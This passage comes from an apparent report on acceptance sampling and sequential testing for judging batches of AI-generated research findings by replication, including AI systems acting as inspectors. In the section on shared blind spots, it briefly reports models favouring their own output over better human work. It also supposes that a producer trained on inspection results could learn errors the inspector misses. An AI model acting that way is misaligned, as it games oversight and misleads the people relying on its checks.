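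This claim is attractive, and "59 out of 59 replicated" is easy to explain, but even good systems would often fail the test. A system with a true defect rate of 1 percent passes only 55 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 2 percent passes 30 percent of the time.

A smaller sample does not solve this because it fails good batches too often. With no defects allowed, 15 replications, instead of the 60 in the running example, are enough to limit the consumer's risk at a 15 percent defect rate to 10 percent. But a batch with the acceptable defect rate of 5 percent then fails 54 percent of the time, and the extra 45 replications are needed to reduce that rate.

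A rule that allows no defects makes most sense when a single defect would be critical, or when the system's defect rate is so far below the limit that batches rarely fail. A practical weakness in research is that one disputed replication can decide whether the whole batch is accepted, so people who lose from the decision have a strong incentive to argue that the replication went wrong.

### Checking in stages

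A laboratory that replicates 60 findings at once may do more replications than it needs to judge the batch. If the first 20 include 10 defects, for example, the batch has already failed. Double sampling can avoid the unnecessary replications by splitting the work into two rounds.

*Attribute Sampling Plans* compares two plans for a batch of 1,000 with defect-rate thresholds of 1 and 5 percent, the same rates as in Dodge and Romig's telephone example. The single plan checks 134 items and accepts the batch if it finds at most three defects. The double plan first checks 88 items, accepts the batch if it finds at most one defect, and rejects it if it finds four or more. If it finds two or three, the inspector checks 88 more and accepts the batch if the total is at most four. Both plans accept a batch with 5 percent defects about 8 percent of the time. At a defect rate of 1 percent, the double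 plan requires about 106 checks on average, but it requires 176 when the first sample contains two or three defects.

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) lets the laboratory decide after each finding whether to accept the batch, reject it or inspect another finding. The decision depends on a ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at the rejectable rate divided by their probability at the acceptable rate. In the running example, a defect is three times as probable at 15 percent as at 5 percent, so each defect multiplies the ratio by 3. A sound finding has a probability of 85 percent at the rejectable rate and 95 percent at the acceptable rate, so each one multiplies the ratio by about 0.89. The ratio starts at 1. With both risks at 10 percent, the laboratory rejects the batch when the ratio reaches 9 and accepts it when the ratio falls to one ninth.

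If the first 20 findings all replicate, the laboratory can accept the batch at once. One defect delays acceptance until at least the 31st finding, and each further defect delays it by about 11 more findings. The laboratory can reject the batch if both of the first two findings are defective, or three of the first 12, or four of the first 23. Wald's approximation gives an average of about 35 replications when the true defect rate is 5 percent and 25 when it is 15 percent, compared with 60 for the fixed sample.

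Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with risks as low needs fewer observations on average than Wald's test at either of the two specified rates. For an idealised continuous version of the problem with equal risks, Wang (2026) calculated that the average sample is between 36 and 75 percent smaller than a fixed sample. *AgentAssay* (2026), which applies Wald's test to AI agents, gives an example in the same range. Telling a 90 percent success rate from an 80 percent one takes about 109 trials with a fixed sample, but Wald's test takes an average of 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse.

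One drawback for research is time. *Attribute Sampling Plans* considers even double sampling very difficult or impossible when tests are slow, and gives the example of food microbiology, where results take two or three days. If each replication takes a month, a laboratory could run 60 at once and finish in a month, while 35 in succession would take almost three years. Wald's test suits findings that a computer can retest in an hour, such as many results in machine learning. For slower work, testing the findings in a few groups seems a sensible compromise.

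The laboratory must also follow the stopping rule exactly. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) warns that neither fixed nor sequential certificates remain valid if a team watches a dashboard and stops when the number looks good. Suppose a laboratory plans 60 replications but looks after 21, sees one defect, and accepts the batch because 1 in 21 is under 5 percent. A batch with 15 percent defects would show at most one defect in 21 replications more than 15 percent of the time, so this one look already puts the consumer's risk above its limit. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses a newer family of methods whose guarantees hold no matter when the auditor stops, and reports that the audit sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. A laboratory that knows it will be tempted to look early should probably use one of these methods.

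Another way to save replications is to combine them with cheaper evidence. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends Wald's test to cases where an AI judge gives fallible verdicts and a human can give the true answer at a higher cost. For each item, the procedure chooses whether to ask the AI, the human, or both in sequence, in either order. In simulations, it cost up to 39 percent less than the cheaper of using only humans or only AI. For research findings, replication could take the place of the human. But when the AI judge's error rates are unknown, the method needs a pilot sample assessed by both the judge and the human, so every finding in the pilot would require another replication.

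### When the true rate lies between the thresholds

Klie and colleagues tested these plans on two collections of labelled text whose error rates earlier researchers had already established. CoNLL 2003 marks names of people, places and organisations, and 6.42 percent of its 3,380 sentences contain errors. IMDB labels film reviews as positive or negative, and 2.01 percent of its 24,799 labels are wrong. The stricter of their two settings had an acceptable rate of 1 percent and a rejectable rate of 3 percent. Over 1,000 simulated inspections, the average numbers of checks were:

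| Method | CoNLL 2003 (6.42% errors) | IMDB (2.01% errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 585 | 682 |
| Double sample | 720 | 758 |
| Double sample, stopping once rejection is certain | 361 | 683 |
| Sequential test | 92 | 627 |
| Sequential test with an upper limit | 92 | 462 |
| Confidence interval | 803 to 1,389 | 992 to 1,993 |

The sequential test needed a sample less than a sixth the size of the single sample on CoNLL 2003, because an error rate more than twice the rejectable rate can be detected quickly. The ordinary sequential test saved only 8 percent on IMDB, where the error rate is almost exactly halfway between the two thresholds.

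In the 5 and 15 percent example, each defect raises Wald's running ratio and each sound finding lowers it. At a true defect rate of about 9 percent, the two effects balance on average, so the ratio drifts back and forth until it reaches one of the limits by chance. Wald's test has no fixed maximum sample size, so some inspections become very long.

Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, calculated how long Wald's test runs for these thresholds. With both risks at 10 percent and a true rate of 7.7 percent, it averages 40.5 observations, compared with 60 for the fixed sample. But one inspection in a hundred needs about 149 or more. If the laboratory limits both risks to 0.5 percent, the advantage disappears. At a true rate of 8.7 percent, Wald's test then averages 229 observations, and the fixed sample is 224. *Beyond boundaries*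 (2024), a tribute to the statistician Gary Lorden, notes that the average can be much larger than the fixed sample.

An upper limit on the number of observations makes the workload predictable. Klie and colleagues stop at the size of the corresponding single sample and decide by its acceptance number, which is why their figure for IMDB is lower, at 462. Novikov and colleagues instead compute the test with the smallest possible worst-case average number of observations. For the running example, this test averages 38.6 observations in the worst case and never needs more than 128. They also point out that a batch near this worst case has about an even chance of passing, so the inspector does the most work when the decision is least informative. A laboratory that expects its system to be neither clearly good nor clearly bad would gain little from sequential testing and might prefer to estimate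 the rate.

The comparison with acceptance sampling is not quite fair, because the confidence intervals in the table estimate the error rate to within one percentage point, while the other methods only accept or reject. In the more relaxed setting, which asks for an estimate within two points, an interval for IMDB could need 260 checks, while the single sample needed 305. The unlimited sequential test averaged 620 checks on IMDB in that setting, which looks odd because the true error rate was practically equal to the acceptable rate of 2 percent, where Wald's approximation predicts about 110. The 92 checks on CoNLL 2003 agree well with the same theory, so the main finding does not depend on the IMDB average.

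Sequential plans need some caution with isolated batches. The plans in BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, the British edition of the international standard, are meant mainly for samples from a continuing process. The standard allows them for a single batch if the batch is large and the expected defect rate is well below 10 percent. A batch from an AI system whose findings are wrong 15 percent of the time doesn't meet the second condition.

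### What the consumer's risk does not mean

A consumer's risk of 10 percent means that a batch with a 15 percent defect rate has a 10 percent chance of passing. It can sound as if only one accepted batch in ten is bad, because people who read the plan want to know the reverse, the probability that a batch that passed has a high defect rate.

Even people who know the method well can make this mistake. Klie and colleagues write that an accepted batch has an error rate below the acceptable rate "with a chance of β", where β is the consumer's risk. With β at 10 percent, this literally means that an accepted batch has only a 10 percent chance of being good. They presumably meant a 10 percent chance of being bad, but that does not follow from the consumer's risk either.

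Suppose two AI systems each produce 1,000 batches, and every batch has a defect rate of either 5 or 15 percent. A laboratory inspects each batch with 60 replications and an acceptance number of five.

| | Careful system | Careless system |
|---|---|---|
| Batches with 5% defects | 900 | 100 |
| Of these, accepted | 829 | 92 |
| Batches with 15% defects | 100 | 900 |
| Of these, accepted | 10 | 87 |
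| Share of accepted batches that are bad | 1% | 49% |

The plan and the consumer's risk are the same for both systems. If every batch from a third system had 15 percent defects, about 97 of its 1,000 batches would pass, and all of them would be bad.

Göb and colleagues show that two official documents use the word "risk" for these two things. In the ISO vocabulary standard 3534-2, risk is the probability of a wrong decision given a certain defect rate. In JCGM 106, a guide from the international organisations for measurement, it is the probability that the batch is good or bad given the observed result. Göb and colleagues regard the two as complementary. A laboratory designing a plan can use the ISO risks because it knows which defect rates it wants to pass or fail, though it does not yet know what the sample will contain. Göb and colleagues call these risks "operationally useless" at inspection,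 when the laboratory knows the result but not the true rate.

To calculate the JCGM probability, the laboratory needs to know or assume how often the system produces batches of each quality (a prior distribution), such as the split of 900 and 100 in the table. This requirement is the main disadvantage of the JCGM version. Dodge and Romig could promise protection that did not depend on the producer's record because they promised something weaker than the JCGM probability.

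The difference is greatest for batches that only just pass. For a batch of 1,200 and a quality limit of 4 percent, ISO's most widely used table prescribes 80 checks and accepts up to seven defects, although seven out of 80 is almost 9 percent. The table is lenient because it is meant to pass nearly all batches at the limit. Göb and colleagues calculated the probability that a batch exceeds the limit if it passes with the maximum number of defects. The probability was high under both priors they tried, and close to certainty for plans with small samples and high limits. A laboratory should therefore publish the number of defects it found as well as the verdict, because five defects out of 60 and none are very different results even when the plan accepts both.

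### The average defect rate after inspection

Someone who uses findings from many batches may care less about any one batch than about the average quality of everything that gets through. Industrial inspectors have a formula for this, the average outgoing defect rate:

Average outgoing defect rate = Pa × p × (N − n) / N

Here p is the defect rate before inspection and Pa is the probability that a batch passes. The last factor is the unsampled share of the batch. It is included because the inspector replaces any defects found in the sample, so only the unsampled part of a passed batch can still contain them. The formula also assumes that the inspector checks all of a rejected batch and replaces every defect, as Dodge and Romig prescribed, so that the batch has no defects left.

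Fully inspecting failed batches limits the long-run average defect rate after inspection, however bad the system becomes. A very good system produces few defects to begin with. If the system is very bad, nearly every batch fails, and full inspection removes the defects. The outgoing rate is therefore highest between these extremes. For the running plan and batches of 1,000 findings, it peaks at about 5 percent, when about 7 percent of incoming findings are defects.

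Full inspection of rejected batches does most of the work, and its cost rises quickly:

| Defect rate before inspection | Average outgoing defect rate | Average replications per batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3% | 134 |
| 7% | 5.0% | 287 |
| 15% | 1.4% | 909 |

A laboratory that can run only 60 replications per batch will probably withhold rejected batches instead of fully correcting them, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose 15 percent of the findings in every batch from a system are defective. About one batch in ten passes by chance, and even after the laboratory removes the defects it found in the sample, about 14 percent of the findings in that batch are still wrong. The formula gives 1.4 percent because it averages these batches with a much larger number of fully corrected ones. Withholding rejected batches reduces the number of false findings the laboratory releases,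 but if all batches are equally bad, it hardly changes the percentage of released findings that are false.

Inspection without full replication can still improve average quality if batches differ, because worse batches fail more often. In the example of the careful system, 10 percent of batches were bad before inspection and 1 percent afterwards. But the improvement depends on the mixture of batches the system produces, so the plan cannot guarantee it.

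Even with full replication, the limit would apply only to the average defect rate across batches. Hald explains that Dodge and Romig designed this kind of plan for factories where batches are mixed together in a common storeroom. A database that pools findings from hundreds of batches is reasonably similar. But a scientist who takes all her findings from one accepted batch gets that batch's defect rate, which may be well above the average.

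## Replication as a fallible test

The plan with 60 replications and an acceptance number of five assumes that every replication gives the right answer. Real replications sometimes fail on true findings, for example because the new study was too small, and sometimes pass false ones. The probability that a true finding fails is the false alarm rate, f, and the probability that a false finding passes is the miss rate, m. Even a fairly small f can make the plan reject good batches often.

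### What false alarms do to a sampling plan

If a share p of a batch's findings are defects, the laboratory should expect this share of its replications to fail:

Expected failure rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

The first term covers the defects that replication catches, and the second covers sound findings that fail by mistake. Suppose both error rates are 10 percent and the batch has the acceptable defect rate of 5 percent. A sample of 60 then contains about three false findings and 57 true ones. On average, replication catches 2.7 of the false findings but also fails 5.7 of the true ones. That makes about eight failures, or 14 percent of the sample, and two-thirds of them are sound findings.

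| True defect rate | Expected failure rate | Batch passes if replication is perfect | Batch passes if f and m are 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 100% | 44% |
| 5% | 14% | 92% | 14% |
| 10% | 18% | 44% | 3% |
| 15% | 22% | 10% | 0.5% |

The plan now almost never passes a bad batch, but it also rejects an acceptable batch 86 percent of the time and more than half of all batches with no defects. Raising the acceptance number to 12 would let good batches through again. However, a batch with 15 percent defects would then pass 42 percent of the time, so the laboratory also needs a larger sample.

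False alarms do more damage than misses because a decent batch contains many more true findings than false ones. At a defect rate of 5 percent, there are 19 true findings that could be wrongly flagged for every false one that could be missed. Health programmes use surveys of intestinal worms to decide how often to treat a whole district, and Kazienga, Coffeng and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage lot quality assurance sampling framework for monitoring and evaluation*, found that false alarms do more damage there too. For decisions around an infection rate of 2 percent, they recommend tests that wrongly flag at most 2 percent of healthy people, which matters more than the share of real infections a test detects.

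### Antibody tests in Haiti

Health workers have for years used a form of acceptance sampling to classify areas as high or low on a measure such as the share of people infected. Fulcher, Clisbee and colleagues redesigned these plans for tests that make mistakes in *Adapting Lot Quality Assurance Sampling to accommodate imperfect diagnostic tests* (2022). The health organisation Zanmi Lasante wanted to know which of its eleven facilities in Haiti had many staff with COVID-19 antibodies. It chose thresholds of 5 and 15 percent and limited both risks to 10 percent. With a perfect test, the largest hospital would have needed 60 tests and an acceptance number of five, the same as the plan above.

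The team believed its antibody test was wrong 10 percent of the time in each direction. Correcting for these errors increased the plan for the largest hospital to 149 tests, with an acceptance number of 26. Test errors narrow the gap between the two expected failure rates from ten points to eight and make the failure count more variable.

Small facilities had more trouble meeting the limits on both risks. A clinic with 108 workers had to test 98 of them instead of 39. At a hospital with 110 workers, no plan met both limits, and testing 108 people still left one of the risks at 13 percent. Testing nearly everyone would remove nearly all the uncertainty if the test were perfect, but a fallible test leaves some uncertainty even when everyone is tested. Similarly, a laboratory that replicates every finding in a small batch is still left with the uncertainty caused by errors in replication.

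False positives add to the count, so the uncorrected plan classifies low-prevalence hospitals as high 86 percent of the time, which matches the table above. The article's text mistakenly says that the plan classifies 86 percent of high-prevalence samples as low. The same swap seems to affect a second result. Fulcher and colleagues simulated what happens if the test wrongly flags 11 percent of people without antibodies when the designers assumed 10 percent. The risk that rises from 10 to 16 percent must be that of classifying a low-prevalence site as high, although the text names the opposite error.

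The team decided the method was unsuitable for Zanmi Lasante because nobody knew the accuracy of the antibody tests precisely enough. Early validation studies had used fewer than 200 samples. Even with 200 samples, a measured error rate of 10 percent is uncertain by about four percentage points either way, and a difference of one point was enough to make the plan fail.

Replication is probably worse off. The maker of an antibody test can try it on blood from people whose infection other tests have confirmed, but there is no comparable store of findings that everyone knows to be true or false. A laboratory that cannot pin down f to within a point or so should not promise a producer's risk of 10 percent. It may still be able to reduce f, and the payoff is large. These are the approximate samples needed to separate 5 from 15 percent defects, with both risks at 10 percent:

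| False alarm rate and miss rate, each | Findings to check |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60 |
| 10% | 150 |
| 25% | 550 |
| 40% | 4,000 |

Cutting the false alarm rate alone from 10 to 2 percent reduces the sample size from about 150 to 83, while the same cut in the miss rate alone reduces it to about 130.

One inexpensive way to do this is to repeat each failed replication and count a defect only if both attempts fail. The false alarm rate drops from 10 to 1 percent, while the miss rate rises from 10 to 19 percent because a false finding can pass on either attempt. With these rates, a sample of 89 findings and an acceptance number of seven meet both limits. Including repeats, the laboratory runs between 101 and 109 replications on average, about a third fewer than under the plan without repeats. The calculation assumes that the two attempts are independent, but if a true finding failed because the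 new hospital's patients were unusual, a repeat at the same hospital will probably fail too.

### Correcting the estimated defect rate

Fulcher and colleagues recommend estimating the rate, with an adjustment for test errors, when the accuracy of the test is uncertain. The adjustment comes from solving the earlier formula for p:

p = (observed failure rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

If 21 of 150 replications fail, the observed failure rate is 14 percent. With f and m both at 10 percent, the estimated defect rate is 0.04 divided by 0.8, or 5 percent. Dividing by 0.8 also makes the margin of error 25 percent wider. If f and m add up to 100 percent, the formula divides by zero. True and false findings then fail replication equally often, so the results can't be used to distinguish them. The estimate is negative when fewer replications fail than f alone would produce. This can happen by chance, but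 in a large sample it means that the laboratory has set f too high.

The estimate depends heavily on f. With 14 percent of replications failing and a miss rate of 10 percent, different assumptions give these results:

| Assumed false alarm rate | Estimated defect rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10.6% |
| 8% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 5.0% |
| 12% | 2.6% |
| 14% | 0% |

More replications do not correct an error in the assumed f. A sample of 60 gives a margin of about 11 percentage points either way, and a sample of 6,000 reduces it to about one point. But if the laboratory assumes f is 5 percent when it is really 10 percent, the larger sample only makes it more confident in an estimate of 10.6 percent, double the true rate. Each point of error in f moves the estimate by about 1.2 points, whatever the sample size. If f is uncertain by four points either way, that uncertainty matters as much as sampling error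 at about 300 replications. Beyond that, the laboratory would do better to spend its money on measuring f.

An error in the assumed miss rate does less harm here. If the laboratory assumes a miss rate of 10 percent and the real rate is 30 percent, it will estimate a defect rate of 3.8 percent instead of 5 percent.

Comparing two systems is easier than rating one. If the same laboratory replicates both systems' findings in the same way, the false alarms largely cancel out:

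Difference in failure rates = difference in defect rates × (1 − f − m)

Suppose 14 percent of one system's findings fail to replicate and 22 percent of another's do. Sampling error aside, the second system is worse, and the true gap is at least eight points, even if f and m are unknown. This assumes that f is the same for both systems, which may not be true. A system that reports many small effects will have more false alarms than one that reports only large ones.

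### How often human replications go wrong

The best recent evidence on replication comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA to study the credibility of social science. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They used the original materials where they could and had other researchers review each plan in advance. Counting each paper once, 49 percent replicated, meaning the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Another 40 percent showed no significant effect, and 10 percent showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

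It is tempting to conclude that half of the original claims were false. But the failure rate mixes false findings with false alarms, and nobody knows f. If a claim has no real effect behind it and the replication is sound, chance alone lets it pass about 2.5 percent of the time. With that miss rate, a failure rate of 51 percent has very different meanings:

| False alarm rate | Share of original findings that were false |
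|---|---|
| 5% | 49% |
| 35% | 25% |
| 50% | 1% |

Statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size, sets a lower limit on f. The SCORE replications had a median power of 99.6 percent to detect effects as large as the original papers reported. But the median effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original papers and only 0.10 in the replications. Some shrinkage is normal, because selecting only positive results also selects lucky overestimates. The median replication had 545 observations, enough to detect a correlation of 0.25 almost every time but one of 0.10 only about 65 percent of the time. If the real effects are about as small as the replications suggest, f could be around 35 percent in large and careful studies.

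In *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) go further and argue that low replication rates are a poor measure of a field's quality. They fitted a model to about 180,000 results from medicine, economics, psychology and other fields. For significant results like those in SCORE, the model gives a 73 percent chance that an exact repeat would again be significant in the same direction, but a 99 percent chance that the original direction was right. An inspector who counted every failed repeat as a defect would report a defect rate of 27 percent, although only about 1 percent of the findings pointed the wrong way.

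They also object to sorting findings into true and false. They argue that effects are rarely exactly zero, and that the chance of a significant result rises gradually with the size of the effect relative to the noise. But acceptance sampling requires a yes or no for every finding. A laboratory can provide one by defining a defect as an effect in the wrong direction, or one below a stated size. However, f is then an average over strong and weak effects, so a value measured on strong effects will be too low for a batch of weak ones.

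Their optimism explicitly excludes research there is reason to distrust, and it probably doesn't fully apply to SCORE. The real replications succeeded less often than the model's 73 percent, even though their samples were typically more than twice the size of the originals. Low power also doesn't easily explain why one paper in ten produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. Some of the original claims were probably wrong, or true only under the original conditions.

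Changed conditions can cause false alarms that a larger sample can't remove. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which features of Obama mattered to the original claim, and the team can get this wrong. A team testing a claim about one drug and one group of patients has fewer such choices to make, but still has some.

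Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 29 to 75 percent. The most lenient criterion pools the original and new data, so a weak replication can count as a success if the original result was strong. The strictest requires the original effect to fall within the replication's margin of error, so a finding can fail because the new effect is *larger*. Analysts can also get different results from the same data. In another part of SCORE, at least five teams reanalysed each of 100 papers, and they got exactly the original result only a third of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). A laboratory must therefore fix the criterion and the analysis before it draws the sample, and it needs an f measured under the same criterion.

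None of these figures estimates f for AI-generated findings. SCORE covered positive claims about people that were published in well-known journals. If an AI system reports that one training method beats another, a laboratory may be able to repeat the experiment hundreds of times on new data, so f could be far lower. For a claim about voters, f could be just as high as in SCORE.

### AI systems as inspectors

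If AI systems could do the replications, laboratories could check much larger samples. The value of those samples would depend on the AI's own false alarm and miss rates, which people have so far measured mainly on easier tasks.

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how to measure both false alarms and missed errors. The organisers randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce published social science results from the original data and code. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some had to let ChatGPT lead without reading the article, data or code themselves. The organisers had already reproduced the chosen results, so a team that failed to do so had raised a false alarm. The organisers also included studies with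 coding errors that they knew about but had not made public.

| | Human only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Implied false alarm rate | 6% | 9% | 63% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

The 37 percent figure is out of date, because the teams used ChatGPT models from 2024 and newer models have saturated CORE-Bench, a similar test. Brodeur and colleagues call the figure a lower bound. The comparison between the human-only and AI-assisted teams may be less dated. Both kinds of team reproduced results about equally often, but the AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors. An inspector can thus raise few false alarms and still miss many errors, so a high score on reproducing correct results is little evidence about m.

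Some automated checks may raise m by design. The prototype in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) writes code from a paper's description of its methods, runs it on the original data and compares the output with the published table. If the two differ, the model revises the code and tries again until they match closely or it runs out of attempts. This is a sensible way to work out what a vague methods section meant, but it is risky as an inspection, because a model that has the published result and many attempts may find an analysis that reproduces the result even if that analysis is wrong. In a replication used for acceptance sampling, the analysis should be final before anyone compares the results.

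Having an AI read and judge a finding would be cheaper still. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a related skill by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. The other models scored lower, down to about 41 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, and with so few pairs each score is uncertain by about ten points, so nearly all the models may have done no better than guessing.

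The models' errors were systematic. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told them not to. The human judgments used as the standard are also unreliable. Before discussing their disagreements, researchers had the same preference only 53 percent of the time, and they spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion.

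Choosing between proposals is a different task from deciding whether a finding is true, so these scores don't give f and m directly, but they do give a sense of how accuracy affects sample size. An inspector who judged individual findings with 60 percent accuracy would have error rates of about 40 percent and would need about 4,000 judgements to match 60 perfect ones. Experts in SCORE predicted the outcomes of 132 replications and were right about three-quarters of the time. The New York Times reports that the programme's AI predictions were not yet reliable. At 75 percent accuracy, the sample falls to about 550. That many quick predictions might well cost less than 150 replications, but the laboratory would still have to know the predictors' false alarm rate to within about one percentage point.

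### When producer and inspector share blind spots

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. An inspector with this bias would pass too many of its own findings, including false ones, and the laboratory would overrate the system.

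The same thing can happen without favouritism. Suppose an AI system compares drugs A and B without adjusting for how ill the patients were. If a copy of the same model designs the replication, it may omit the same adjustment. The false claim will then pass at a second hospital where doctors also give drug A to healthier patients. Human researchers repeat such mistakes too, and Tyner and colleagues warn that an original study and its replication can share confounding factors or faulty measures.

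If the inspector makes the same mistake as the system that produced the findings, replication can miss a large part of the defect rate. Suppose 10 percent of the system's findings are false, and half of those come from a shared mistake. The inspector catches 90 percent of the other false findings and none of the shared ones, so its true miss rate is 55 percent. With a false alarm rate of 10 percent, 13.5 percent of the replications fail. A laboratory that believes the miss rate is 10 percent will calculate a defect rate of 4.4 percent, less than half the true rate. Replicating more findings with the same inspector will not correct this error.

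Adding a second copy of the inspector doesn't help either, because both copies share the same flaws and will agree even when they are wrong. Planted errors, like those in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, are better, but they measure the miss rate only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. An inspector might catch every typical human coding mistake but overlook the mistakes that its own model tends to make. This problem gets worse if developers train the producer on inspection results, because it may learn to make errors that the inspector misses.

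The inspector should therefore differ from the producer as much as the budget allows. Using a model from another company is easy and can change the results substantially. When Chen and colleagues ran their fabrication check on the same 30 papers with Claude Code and with Codex, Codex reported more than twice as many fabrications. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they may share mistakes. Changing the method is probably more effective. For example, a randomised trial of drugs A and B removes the problem of healthier patients even if nobody thought of it.

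A laboratory that relies on AI inspectors can also measure what they miss by having an independent human team recheck a random selection of the findings that passed. Rechecking the findings that failed can only uncover false alarms, though people often want to do this because developers dispute the failures.

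## What a sample says about the findings nobody checked

Suppose a laboratory has solved these problems and its replications always give the right answer. If it replicates 60 findings from a batch of 400, it must still judge the other 340 (the remainder) from the results. An old theorem seems to show that the sample cannot help it judge the remainder.

### Mood's theorem

The American statistician Alexander Mood published the theorem in 1943. It concerns a stable process, in which every finding has the same chance p of being a defect and no finding affects another. The number of defects in the sample is then statistically independent of the number in the remainder. A laboratory that already knows p learns nothing about the remainder from the sample.

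Suppose someone rolls a ten-sided die 400 times, writes each result on a card, and counts every 1 as a defect. If 60 cards drawn at random include twelve 1s instead of the expected six, the other 340 still contain 34 on average, because the rolls are independent.

The algebra is short. Let r be the number of defects in a sample of n, s the number in the remainder of N − n, and q = 1 − p. The probability of getting exactly r and s is:

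P(r, s) = C(n, r) pʳ qⁿ⁻ʳ × C(N − n, s) pˢ qᴺ⁻ⁿ⁻ˢ

The first half of the formula contains r but not s, and the second contains s but not r. Because the joint probability splits this way, r and s are independent.

This is consistent with the calculations for a batch with a fixed number of defects. If 400 findings include exactly 40 defects, a sample with ten of them leaves 30 in the remainder and a sample with two leaves 38, so a worse sample means fewer defects in the remainder. But the laboratory does not know the total, and a bad sample is also evidence that the total is high. When a stable process made the batch, these two effects cancel exactly, and the sample result does not change the expected number of defects in the remainder.

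They don't cancel for every process. In general, the covariance between the two counts is:

Cov(r, s) = n(N − n) / (N(N − 1)) × (V − Np̄q̄)

Here V is the variance of the number of defects from batch to batch, p̄ is the average defect rate, and q̄ = 1 − p̄. The term Np̄q̄ is the variance that chance alone would produce. If the batches vary by that much, the covariance is zero. Bad samples tend to come with bad remainders if the batches vary more, and with good remainders if they vary less, perhaps because someone has evened them out. The value of a batch verdict therefore depends on whether batches vary more than they would by chance.

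### Rejecting batches by chance

The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* shows how an ordinary sampling plan performs when batches do not differ in this way. In its example, each batch has 50 parts, and the inspector checks five and rejects the batch if any is defective. On average, 4 percent of parts are defective, and the defective parts are spread among the batches purely by chance.

The plan rejects 18.5 percent of the batches, and the accepted ones are 3.6 percent defective. The small improvement from 4 percent comes entirely from the five parts in each batch that the inspector checked and found to be good. The other 45 still include 1.8 defective parts on average, which is 4 percent of the 45 and 3.6 percent of the full 50. The rejected batches are hardly worse, at about 3.7 percent defective, once the inspector has removed the defective parts found in the samples.

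The plan with 60 replications and an acceptance number of five has the same problem. Suppose 10 percent of a system's findings are wrong, month after month. Out of 1,000 batches, about 437 pass and 563 fail, and the unchecked findings in both groups have an average defect rate of 10 percent. If the laboratory withholds the failed batches, it withholds more than 190,000 unchecked findings that are just as good as the ones it releases.

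This complicates the advice to build each batch from one model version and one set of prompts. Such batches are uniform inside, as the calculations require. But if the same unchanged system produces all of them, they may also be no different from each other, and then accepting some and rejecting others is pointless.

### What Allison and Ude got wrong

In January 1991, Allison and Ude argued in the magazine *Quality Australia* that a sample contains no information about the lot it came from, because the sample and the remainder are independent. Two months later, Barnett replied in *The Validity of Sampling Theory ...... A Response* (1991) that they had "got it all wrong".

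His main point is that a lot includes its sample. If X is the number of defects in the whole batch and the laboratory knows p, the expected total after sampling is:

E[X | r] = (N − n)p + r

If a batch contains 400 findings and the known defect rate is 10 percent, the laboratory expects 40 defects before sampling. If it then finds ten defects in a sample of 60, it should expect 44 in the batch, and if it finds two, it should expect 36. The correlation between the number of defects in the sample and the number in the whole batch is the square root of n/N, which is 0.39 here, and sampling reduces the variance of the estimated total by n/N, or 15 percent. The number of defects in the sample is therefore related to the number in the batch but not to the number in the remainder, which Barnett concedes "seems strange".

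His logic is right, but his correction is less useful than it sounds, because in both cases the laboratory expects 34 defects among the 340 unchecked findings. The totals of 44 and 36 differ only in the number of defects it has already found.

Barnett also considers an inspector who replaces every defective item in the sample with a tested good one. All the defects left in the lot are then outside the sample, so the sample count no longer indicates the lot's quality. A laboratory that removes failed findings before releasing a batch is in almost the same position. If it removes ten defects, it releases 390 findings and expects 8.7 percent of them to be wrong, and if it removes two, it releases 398 and expects 8.5 percent.

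The statistician Deming states the objection in two ways in *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*. In one passage he writes that samples from a stable process give no information about the rest, which is correct if p is known. In another he writes that testing the samples is no more informative about the lots than tossing coins, which is the mistake Barnett found in Allison and Ude.

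The practical question is less disputed. Barnett accepts that, for a stable process, the sample is not a sound basis for deciding whether to inspect the rest of the batch. The sample can still help estimate how many defects the whole batch contains. It can also help estimate p when p is unknown, as it usually is for a new AI system.

### When batches really differ

Now suppose that half of a system's batches have a defect rate of 5 percent and half have 15 percent, perhaps because the system sometimes works from poor data. The average is still 10 percent. Out of 1,000 batches, the 60-replication plan gives these results:

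| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Batches with 5% defects | 461 | 39 |
| Batches with 15% defects | 48 | 452 |
| Average defect rate in the remainders | 6% | 14% |

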